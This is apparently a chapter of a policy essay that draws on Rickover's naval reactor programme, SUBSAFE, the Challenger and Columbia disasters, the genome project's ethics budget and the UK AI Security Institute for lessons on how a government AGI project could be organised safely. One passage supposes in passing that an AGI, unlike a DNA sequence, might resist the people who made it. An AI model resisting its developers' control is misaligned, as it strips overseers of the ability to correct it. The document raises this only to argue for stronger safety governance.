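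The government's weapons plants went to a different agency, and then to the Department of Energy, which continued to regulate most of their safety itself. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the plants until 1988, and the board could only make recommendations, not order a halt. A government AGI project would resemble these plants more than a private power station, since the government would own the system and could cite national security to keep outsiders away.

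## Naval reactors and the Space Shuttle

Naval Reactors designs and oversees the nuclear plants in American submarines and aircraft carriers. The office belonged to both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and it had a far better safety record than the commission's weapons plants. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it from its creation in the late 1940s until 1982. NASA also had dangerous machinery, tight schedules and able engineers, but it lost two Space Shuttles and 14 astronauts. Comparing the two helps show how much safety depends on a worried leader and how much on the organisation around that leader.

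### How Rickover ran naval reactors

The navy sent Rickover, an engineering officer, to Oak Ridge in 1946 to learn about reactors. He wanted a nuclear submarine, and the first one, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. Nobody seems to have chosen him because he worried about accidents. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he told a House subcommittee that he had understood from the start how serious a reactor accident would be. He said this thirty years later, two months after Three Mile Island, but the way he had built the programme fits the claim.

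Rickover insisted that one person be responsible for everything. In most government work, he said, different officials handle research, construction, training and repairs, and when something fails each can blame the others. He held one post in the navy and another in the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could direct both the navy's engineers and the commission's laboratories. By 1979 he was responsible for 153 reactors.

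The joint post also protected Rickover, because an admiral who disliked his decisions had no authority over his civilian role. He testified that Congress and the commission had always supported him, but that the navy had been less consistent. In the early 1950s navy boards twice passed him over for promotion, and he would have had to retire if members of Congress had not intervened.

Hyman Rickover chose the officers himself. Candidates with good enough college records travelled to Washington, where several of his senior staff interviewed them before he did. Those he accepted spent six months studying theory and then learned to run a working reactor on land before they joined a ship. His own staff approved the curriculum, so that nobody else could lower the standard.

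Rickover's headquarters engineers reviewed and approved the contractors' designs in detail, and he several times stopped work so that equipment could be redesigned or rebuilt. About a quarter of these engineers had been in the programme for more than 20 years, so they could argue with contractors on equal terms. According to the Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners and their supporters, Argonne National Laboratory did good early work on the *Nautilus* plant but would not accept his office's technical direction. He therefore set up a new laboratory under Westinghouse and moved the work there.

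Rickover also wanted the basic design to be cautious, because he thought adding safety equipment to a poor design made it more complicated and less reliable. His engineers planned for the worst credible conditions. They cooled the reactors with ordinary water, whose behaviour they knew well, and made the plants stable enough to withstand expected disturbances without immediate action by the crew. When people pressed him to make submarines lighter by cutting the radiation shielding, he answered that removing 100 tons would make a typical submarine only 2 per cent lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

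The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a committee of outside experts reviewed the safety of Rickover's ships, but the navy did not need a licence from either. Naval Reactors therefore had no independent safety authority above it. Rickover was responsible both for delivering reactors and for making them safe, an arrangement that had worked badly for civilian reactors under his former subordinate Milton Shaw.

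The results may have differed partly because Rickover remained responsible for his reactors after they entered service, whereas Shaw developed reactors that power companies would run. The captain of every nuclear ship had to write to Rickover regularly about problems with the plant, so he would hear about any fault he had overlooked in design.

### The accident record

Rickover testified in 1979 that naval reactors had run for more than 1,800 reactor-years at sea without an accident. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the second Shuttle disaster, wrote in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the total had passed 5,500 reactor-years by August 2003, still without a reactor accident.

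The record depends on what the navy counts as an accident. The abstract of Rickover's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1976) states the claim more exactly as no accident that damaged the reactor fuel, so lesser faults could happen without breaking the record. Even a perfect record can't prove that the risk is tiny. If the true chance of an accident were 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of none in 5,500 reactor-years.

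### The *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably failed and let sea water into the engine room. The water probably damaged electrical equipment, which made the reactor shut down. Without power, the crew could not drive the submarine to the surface. The system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks also failed, probably because ice blocked its air lines.

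The reactor apparently did what its designers intended, so this was not a reactor accident. But an automatic shutdown that protects a reactor can endanger a submarine that needs its engines, and Rickover's office later changed its procedures so that crews could restart the reactor more quickly.

Two months after the sinking, the navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme covering the parts that keep the sea out of a submarine or help the submarine recover from flooding. Builders must keep records proving that the material and workmanship of each of these parts meet the requirements. The navy restricted the depth and manoeuvres of existing submarines until inspectors had certified them again.

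A manager in charge of a submarine's cost and schedule can't relax a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from both the engineers responsible for the requirement and a separate organisation that checks compliance. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that his office, which handled the navy's ship design and engineering, was the authority for those requirements. This arrangement is much closer to an independent safety authority than anything in Rickover's programme.

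Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. In the four decades after SUBSAFE began it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and had not completed the certification. The contrast exaggerates the programme's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats, or collisions that better pipes would not have prevented. Still, the navy's leaders became concerned about safety because of a disaster and turned that concern into rules within months, and Rickover did not run the resulting programme.

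### The case against Rickover

Senior officers spent years asking Rickover to give up his interviews and accept anyone who met a written academic standard. He replied that good grades could not show whether someone could be trusted with a reactor at sea under difficult conditions. That is reasonable, but the interviews let one man's impression decide thousands of careers. Candidates described being insulted and seated in a chair with shortened front legs that made them slide forward. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the navy in the early 1970s, thought Rickover had gained independent power and served his programme at the navy's expense.

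Other critics wanted smaller, cheaper reactors. Rickover testified that every such proposal he had seen gave up sound engineering for better performance on paper. He may have been right, but nobody inside the programme could have overruled him if he was wrong.

A leader independent enough to resist pressure on safety can also escape ordinary supervision. Rickover's control became harder to justify as he aged. In 1981 a new submarine, the *La Jolla*, briefly went out of control during a trial he was directing. In 1982 he told Congress that the navy secretary had said "he wanted my termination with the Navy within three to six months". *Admiral Rickover's Final Testimony to Congress*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, claims that only President Reagan could dismiss him, because of his civilian position. He left at 82. Three years later the navy censured him for accepting gifts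 worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, a company that built his submarines.

### *Challenger*

NASA had almost the opposite problem, since many people shared responsibility for the Shuttle and warnings got lost between them. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each Shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in sections, and at each joint two rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping. The second was meant to seal the joint if the first failed.

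Thiokol's engineers expected pressure inside the booster to tighten the joints, but a 1977 test showed that it opened them. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". In January 1978 he drafted a memo, signed by his chief, warning that a leak could cause "catastrophic failure". In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to that memo or to a stronger one a year later.

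Hot gas damaged an O-ring on the second Shuttle flight, in 1981. In December 1982 Marshall's managers formally accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup, so the failure of one ring might destroy the Shuttle. They kept flying it, and in July 1985, after worse damage, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until someone resolved the problem or signed a waiver. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior officials who would approve *Challenger*'s launch, knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

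That same month Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to his managers that without urgent work on the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". The Online Ethics Center reproduces his memo.

On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints, and raised this with Marshall in a telephone conference at 5:45 that evening. Two Marshall managers later disagreed about what they had heard. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz thought the engineers were only raising questions, and he told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had decided not to pass the matter up.

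A larger conference began at about 8:45. Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. Mulloy objected that the data did not support such a limit, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately with their engineers. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching. Jerry Mason, the general manager, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers decided among themselves to recommend the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager in Utah signed it. The next day, *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

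Mulloy told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the engineers' version of that evening, as the press had reported it, "at best may be misleading". He had a point about their evidence, because their charts did not show the temperatures of the undamaged flights, and one flight had suffered damage at 75°F, so the connection with cold looked weak. A full comparison would have been much more alarming, since all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. The engineers had the data they needed but only a few hours to present it to managers who expected them to prove that the launch was dangerous.

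### One in 100,000

Richard Feynman, who had warned the Oak Ridge plant about its uranium during the war, served on the commission. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and NASA's managers at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

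The managers' figure did not come from experience. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful work might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 but not to 1 in 1,000. The managers answered that a crewed flight's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

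Engineers also disagreed with each other about the chance of a failure in the main engines alone. The lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000, came from engineers at the company that made and sold the engines. Engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100.

Two of the first 113 shuttle flights ended in disaster, including the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, according to Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*. If the risk of disaster had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 31 per cent. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been less than one in a million.

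Managers could believe their figure partly because damaged Shuttles kept returning safely. On one flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

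He found the same reasoning about the main engines. The original rule for turbine blades required two samples to run without failure for twice as long as NASA meant to use them. After blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. Officials then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the *Challenger* decision, called this process "the normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* defines the term as people gradually coming to treat an abnormal result as normal. According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall center, the commission blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol for failing to act on a hazard they knew about or should have known about. But in Vaughan's account, most of these managers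 followed the rules and sincerely thought the joint was safe enough. If she is right, replacing them with equally sincere people would have changed little. Her account fits the years of erosion better than it fits the evening before the launch, when experienced engineers said plainly that they wanted to wait.

### *Columbia*

After *Challenger*, NASA created a headquarters safety office, as the commission had recommended. But its head could not give orders to the safety staff at NASA's centers, who got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Outside reviewers complained about this in 1990 and again in 1999. By 2003 a single official at the Johnson Space Center had safety duties for the Shuttle programme, the center and headquarters, and in one pre-launch review he had to assess his own work.

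The new danger was foam insulation, which had been breaking off the Shuttle's large fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft since the first flights. Managers had come to treat the damage as a repair issue. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster, but the next Shuttle flew after officials repeated their earlier reasons for thinking foam was harmless.

On 16 January 2003, foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused because nobody had shown that the pictures were needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this backwards, because the engineers had to prove that the wing was damaged without the pictures that could prove it.

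They used a computer model instead, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The title of one slide suggested that the tests had been conservative, while the warning that the conditions were far outside the test data appeared near the bottom. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, but their conclusions reached the managers running the mission as a three-minute item. The managers' chair had privately called the earlier argument for flying with foam damage "lousy", but hurried to conclude that there was no danger. *Columbia* broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

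Managers had also assumed, without studying it, that they could do nothing about serious damage. A later analysis for the board found that a rescue by another Shuttle, though very risky, might have been possible if managers had discovered the hole early enough.

### The board's comparison

The Columbia board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks Air Force rockets before launch. It found that all three kept decisions about technical requirements away from people who had to meet a budget or a launch date. The Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs, safety rules and exceptions to those rules. It listed 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the Shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of the waivers had gone at least ten years without review.

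The board also admired how Naval Reactors handled disagreement. Its leaders asked for minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, they were expected to examine the decision critically themselves. Since 1996 the office had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident. NASA had no comparable training on its own disasters, and some of its senior managers had recently attended the navy's course.

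The board cited a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches that the Aerospace Corporation checked, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The two groups used different rockets and carried different payloads, so independent checking can't explain the whole difference.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the Shuttle's engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The executive summary published by Spaceflight Now shows that the board did not prescribe the rest of the organisation in detail. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, expected the pressure to return within a year or so. SpaceNews reported that he told Congress NASA should not "rely upon the intervention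 of management" when it did.

NASA created such an authority, but the head of the agency could still overrule its safety officials. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both advised against launching *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned more of the foam. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, approved the launch anyway. The two men did not appeal, because they thought the risk was mainly to the spacecraft, and the crew could wait on the space station if foam damaged it. *Discovery* returned safely. This was an improvement on 1986, because the person making the decision had heard the objections.

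The Shuttle made 22 flights after *Columbia* without another loss. That is weak evidence that the new arrangements worked, because even with a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight, there was an 80 per cent chance of no losses in 22 flights.

### Leader, organisation or task

The navy had the easier task in several ways. It could accept a heavier reactor to make it safer, whereas the Shuttle's main engines had to produce more thrust for their weight than any before them. Rickover could test a complete plant on land under its worst conditions, but NASA could not fully test a Shuttle without flying it. NASA also gained experience much more slowly than the navy. By 2003 the Shuttles had spent only about three years in orbit altogether.

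But other people found naval and military reactors hard to run safely. An American army reactor in Idaho killed three men in 1961. The same year, the Soviet submarine *K-19* lost its reactor coolant, and eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985 another Soviet submarine reactor exploded during refuelling and killed ten people. The difficulty of spaceflight also does not explain why NASA's managers ignored the specific warnings they had. Waiting for a warmer day might have saved *Challenger*, and asking for pictures of *Columbia* would have taken very little effort.

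Rickover was concerned about the risks. In his last testimony he called nuclear-powered ships a necessary evil and said he would sink them all if he could. But he was not opposed to the technology. Atomic Insights points out that when a senator asked whether civilian reactors could operate safely, he answered "Absolutely, sir". He seems to have thought that the danger was serious but that strict engineering could control it. His concern also suited his ambitions, because one bad accident could have closed foreign ports to his ships and ended the programme.

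NASA's leaders also took an interest in safety. Sean O'Keefe, who then ran the agency, had started a joint study with the navy to learn from its methods. The team formed in August 2002, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), and NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) came out less than a month before *Columbia*'s last launch. O'Keefe's interest in safety did not help the engineers who wanted pictures of the wing, because the people who refused their request worked several levels below him and nobody independent could reverse the decision.

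Organisation therefore probably explains most of the difference between the two programmes by 2003. SUBSAFE is the best evidence for this, because it worked without a leader like Rickover. But Rickover's concern explains much of why Naval Reactors was organised that way. He could build his standards into the programme before there were many ships, or many contractors and admirals with reasons to resist those standards. NASA tried to add independence after each disaster, when the programme already had a schedule to keep.

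Copying one part of Rickover's system might not achieve much. He told the subcommittee about an admiral with failing ships who had asked for a copy of one inspection procedure, hoping it would solve his problem, but it did not. A government AGI project could copy the separate technical authority and the long terms of office, but the authority would also need standards to enforce. Researchers have no agreed test of whether a powerful AI will stay under control. The project could still require its managers to show that a system was safe before they continued, instead of requiring worried staff to show that it was dangerous.

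### Naval Reactors after Rickover

As Rickover left in early 1982, Reagan signed an order that preserved the joint post and gave its holder an eight-year term. Congress made the arrangement law in 1984. The director still answers to both the navy and the Department of Energy, and normally outlasts the officials who might want a quick exception. But Rickover's successor served less than seven of the eight years, and another director left after less than three to become head of the navy.

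Yang, in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, attributes the programme's continued safety largely to the institution Rickover created. The timing supports this view. At its 1979 operating rate, the fleet would have reached about 2,200 reactor-years by Rickover's retirement, so roughly 60 per cent of the 5,500 accident-free reactor-years that the board counted in 2003 came under his successors.

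However, his standards have needed continual enforcement. In 2014 the navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear programme for cheating on the exams that qualified instructors at a training reactor. The cheating had gone undetected for at least seven years. In 2021 a metallurgist admitted that for more than three decades she had falsified strength tests on steel castings for navy submarines. The false results passed an inspection system that depends on written proof, and her employer found them only in 2017, when a laboratory worker noticed that someone had altered the test records.

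## The Human Genome Project and its ethics budget

Rickover set his standards before the navy had many nuclear ships. James Watson acted just as early on the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, but he gave the people who worried about the project money instead of authority. Watson had shared a Nobel prize for working out the structure of DNA. In 1988 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, chose him to lead its part of the project. At the press conference about his appointment, he said part of the budget would fund studies of the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The resulting programme, ELSI, still exists.

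### An answer to a reporter

Eric Juengst, a philosopher who ran the NIH ethics branch in the early 1990s, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that Watson unilaterally set aside 3 to 5 per cent of the budget while answering a reporter's question. The congressional subcommittee that funded NIH was as surprised as the scientists were. Two planning studies had already predicted the main problems, such as insurers and employers rejecting people because of their genes, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay to study them. Watson had sat on the committee that wrote one of those studies, so he was already familiar with the issues, even if he improvised the budget. He said in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that he gave the figure "without thinking" and that nobody had forced him to.

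Watson told the reporters that the problems already existed but that people would associate them with the project. In the later interview he talked about a "genetic underclass" of people who inherit harmful genes, and about tests that could reveal someone's secrets to others. He was also thinking of eugenics. American states had sterilised thousands of people they considered unfit, and similar ideas had inspired the Holocaust. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* treats this history as the background to his announcement, and Watson wrote about it himself in 1990. The laboratory he directed at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, had housed the Eugenics Record Office until 1939.

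*The New Precision Stewards?* agrees that the money was meant to help counter the legacy of eugenics, but points to Watson's own biases about race and sex. Watson had seen the danger of prejudice in genetics but still contributed to it. In 2007 he lost his position at Cold Spring Harbor over his remarks about the intelligence of Africans.

He also had a practical motive. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked." Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who helped direct the programme, note in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that people have long wondered whether he was worried about harm or about the project's funding.

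His earlier record suggests both. In 1971 he published an essay warning that human cloning might be coming and arguing that the public should discuss it first. In 1974 he signed a letter asking scientists to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, but he soon regretted it and campaigned against the resulting restrictions. So he was already worried about what genetics might do to society but had little patience with rules that slowed research, and an ethics budget suited him because it didn't stop any experiments.

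### From a promise to a law

NIH wrote Watson's promise into the project's first five-year plan, and the ethics share rose from 3 to 5 per cent of the grant money. The Department of Energy, which ran a smaller part of the project, contributed 3 per cent of its own genome budget. Juengst says the department was embarrassed into contributing, while Boyer and McEwen credit Congress.

The NIH programme's spending was small by the project's standards. By 1993 it had spent a little over $10 million in total, about as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year. By 1994 the total was almost $20 million. But ethics research costs little compared with sequencing, and according to *Adapt or perish?* the programme made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics research.

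Some of Watson's colleagues disliked the ethics budget. At a briefing in 1990, a senior NIH official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". When Watson answered that the cat was already out of the bag, the official asked, "But why inflate the cat? Why put the cat on TV?"

Watson resigned in April 1992 after quarrelling with the NIH director over gene patents. His promise could have lapsed then, but in June 1993 Congress made it binding. The law, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 285s. Purpose of Institute*, requires the head of the genome institute to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its research money on ethical and legal issues. The requirement lapses for a year if too few proposals pass review. Otherwise, a successor who disliked the programme could have avoided the spending only if Congress changed the law.

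Francis Collins, who took over the project in 1993, did not want to escape its commitment to ethics. He had been searching for a gene that causes breast cancer, and felt personally responsible for potentially "putting thousands of women at risk of discrimination". This concern made him impatient with the ethics programme's histories and philosophical studies, because he wanted advice that governments could use. He paid for two extra staff from the budget for his new laboratories rather than from the ethics grants.

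### What the money bought

Most of the ethics money went to outside scholars through peer-reviewed grants. In its *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which grew out of Watson's office, counts more than 600 projects over 35 years. The Energy Department spent much of its smaller share on education, including museum exhibits, a television series and training for teachers.

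Research on cystic fibrosis testing had some of the clearest results. Scientists were identifying the mutations that cause the disease, so companies would soon be able to offer tests to millions of healthy people who might be carriers. In 1991 the programme funded seven studies of how people understood such tests and reacted to the results. The findings informed an NIH conference in 1997, and two medical societies used its recommendations in their guidelines for doctors.

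A working group of outside advisers, chaired at first by the psychologist Nancy Wexler, tried to influence policy more directly. It asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 would stop employers from rejecting applicants over genetic risks. The commission first said the act covered only existing disabilities, but by 1995, after three years of argument, it had reversed its position.

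The group's task force on insurance concluded that the only sure way to stop health insurers from discriminating was to end pricing by individual risk and cover everybody. Wexler briefed Hillary Clinton, who was leading the White House work on health reform, at an awards dinner. The recommendations went into the administration's bill, which Congress never passed.

Another of its bodies, the Task Force on Genetic Testing, examined how the government should regulate commercial tests. In 1997 it called for outside review of new tests before doctors used them routinely. The health department set up an advisory committee on the subject the next year, but it too could only make recommendations.

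The programme also changed how the project treated its donors. In 1995 it became clear that most of the DNA intended for the first full sequence came from one person. The scientists were not very worried, because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI scholars objected that if anyone identified the donor, the published sequence could expose the donor and the donor's relatives to discrimination. Staff and scientists then wrote rules for recruiting more people with proper consent. Boyer and McEwen call this the programme's first direct contribution to the project's daily work, and admit that it may have caused some delay. The effort succeeded only in part, because about 70 per cent of the final sequence still came from one man, a volunteer from Buffalo, New York, although he had consented under the new rules.

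### The law against genetic discrimination

In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Boyer and McEwen say that the programme's early research on discrimination provided a foundation for the act. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the public record supports part of it. In 1995 the working group and a breast-cancer coalition published recommendations, co-written by Collins, that health insurers should not use genetic information to refuse cover or raise prices. Congresswoman Louise Slaughter introduced the first version of the bill the same year, and the final act contains similar prohibitions.

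The scholars had defined the problem and suggested a remedy before Congress acted. They can't take all the credit, since patient groups lobbied for years and Collins used his position to argue for the bill. Researchers also wanted it, because people who feared discrimination were refusing to join genetic studies. Even with this support, the bill took 13 years to pass, and the act does not cover life or disability insurance.

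### Scholars without authority

In 1992 a House committee complained that the ethics programme had no process for getting timely, independent recommendations to Congress. A background paper for the National Academy of Sciences went further, calling it a basic flaw that the programme had "no authority to affect policy". Juengst replied that the programme's purpose was to train people and produce evidence, which they could take to whichever body had the power to act. He also suspected that the critics wanted Congress to create a national bioethics commission, which would have given them a reason to stress what the programme lacked.

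Juengst's examples show that scholars without authority can have influence if somebody with authority is willing to listen. The employment agency eventually listened, but Congress rejected the health bill. Boyer and McEwen, who are generally proud of the programme, concede that neither the working group nor the grants were well placed to make policy. The working group's second chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 after disagreements over its independence. A review that year recommended a new committee under the health secretary to handle policy, and the programme went back to concentrating on research. *Invigorating ELSI* (2025) still calls the programme's effect on policy "controversial".

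Another criticism was that the programme had no power over the project. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that it studied the social effects of genome research but did too little to steer that research, and that it could not be independent while it was part of the project. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* takes up his point and proposes a 5 per cent share for independent ethics research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

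The scholars did accept limits. When two early grant holders, George Annas and Sherman Elias, ranked the policy questions for research, they did not rate whether the project should go ahead, because they thought the project was the wrong body to pay for an answer. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a campaign group, said it would not seek money from the programme, to keep its views independent.

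Juengst answered that peer review protected the scholars. Several grant holders wrote critically about the project, and one geneticist said he had never seen another federal science programme that "feeds the dogs that bite it". NIH did once cancel a grant for a conference on genetics and crime that reviewers had approved, but it reinstated the money after a national controversy.

The scholars came closest to stopping a separate project, proposed by population geneticists in the early 1990s, to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous peoples. William Schneider, a historian with an ELSI grant, correctly predicted that the plan would cause anger in the developing world, and both NIH and the Energy Department declined to support it. Juengst presents this as ethics putting "the brakes on a juggernaut". But neither agency had started the work or promised anyone a result, so they had little to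 lose by refusing.

### What a fixed share would do for AI

The Human Genome Project never had to choose between its ethics budget and its survival. In 1998 a rival company, Celera, said it would sequence the genome within three years, and the public project moved its finishing date forward by two years, to 2003. Losing would have been embarrassing and might have put useful data under private control, but it would not have made any country less safe. The project kept setting aside a share of its budget for ethics during the race, probably because cutting it would have saved little time. Scientists could go on sequencing while scholars studied issues such as insurance. Scientists complained more when ethics slowed them down, as when scholars wanted researchers to get fresh consent for using stored tissue.

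The research also concerned what employers, insurers and governments might do with genetic knowledge. A DNA sequence cannot resist the people who made it, whereas an AGI might. *An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025) proposes learning from the genetics programme, but the harms it begins with are also social, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice to teenagers. Research on controlling AI would interfere with a programme much more, because a bad test result would be a reason to delay the next training run. The survival of the genome project's ethics budget is therefore weak evidence that a government would keep paying for safety research that gave it reasons to stop development.

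Still, if safety research got a fixed share of an AI programme's budget, researchers would not have to argue for money every year, and their funding would grow with the programme's. Over time, it would pay for a community of specialists, some of them outside the government. If the share were set by statute, it could also outlast the leader who had wanted it.

The genome institute's recent troubles show that a statute protects a programme only partly. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed merging the institute into another body and cutting NIH's budget by about 40 per cent. GenomeWeb's *NIH Funding Cut by 40 Percent in Trump Admin's FY2026 Budget Proposal* reported that officials had begun dismissing dozens of the institute's staff, including its acting director. Congress kept the institute and roughly maintained NIH's budget. But WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved*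 (2026) quotes Jennifer Troyer, who managed the institute's grants until the end of 2025, as saying that awards she had already signed were stopped because the health department, the budget office or the White House had objected. The ethics programme is still inviting applications, but its advisers said in 2026 that the institute urgently needed to tell researchers it still valued their work.

The wording of an AI law would matter as much as the percentage it set aside for safety. Suppose the law made a programme spend 5 per cent of its $20 billion budget, or $1 billion, on "safety". If managers could count guards, background checks and protection against hackers, and these cost $800 million, only $200 million, or 1 per cent of the budget, would be left for keeping control of the AI.

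Money might also be the wrong thing to guarantee, since safety researchers need computing power and access to the newest models. In 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured up to then. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the company had never delivered it. A law could reserve a share of computing power for safety researchers and give them the right to test each model before the next training run. It would also have to name who could halt that run if the tests went badly, because the genome law didn't give its scholars such a power or name anyone else who had it.

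## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced AI, does its own safety research and advises ministers. It doesn't build frontier systems, so it is a testing body and not a government AI programme. Its relationship to the companies whose models it tests is much like that of the scholars whom the Human Genome Project paid to study its effects, who had no authority over the project. The institute is still the closest current example of a state AI organisation started by people who were already concerned about AI safety. Its first chairman warned in a newspaper about losing control of AI two months before he got the job.

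### From an article to an institute

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, who had invested in AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, wrote an essay for the *Financial Times* asking companies to slow the race towards AGI, which he called "God-like AI". Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that it "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He wanted companies to spend more on alignment, compete less and accept some government oversight. He also described an "island" plan, under which researchers could try to build such AI only at a highly secure site with no outside network connection, and could not sell anything from it until they had proved it safe. The plan would have been much closer to a government AI programme than anything Britain has set up since.

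The same month, Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and gave it an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described the new body first as responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability", though safety was already part of the plan. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, traces the institute to this meeting and quotes Sunak's recollection that "the pace of development was surprising even to them".

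In June the government made Hogarth the taskforce's chairman. He reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, according to UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023). By then the taskforce's stated job was to lead safety research and seize the opportunities of AI. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government praised him as an investor and AI specialist, and said the taskforce would copy the speed and freedom of the Vaccine Taskforce, which another investor, Kate Bingham, had led during the Covid pandemic. Later that year Donelan said, in a statement reproduced by the University of Birmingham, that she had wanted "to do things differently, by working with experts in government and industry".

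These statements explain why ministers wanted a well-connected outsider, but they don't explain the choice of someone worried about AI. Ministers almost certainly knew about his essay and still appointed him. Sunak seems to have become concerned while in office, partly through the company heads he met in May. His change of mind therefore probably came first, and it gave people who were already concerned a chance to be appointed.

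Hogarth had to give up a good deal of money. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register kept by the technology department (DSIT), records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and three other AI companies at prices fixed as of June 2023, so that he could not profit from events after his appointment. The Star reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. This makes it hard to see the appointment as a way to help his investments.

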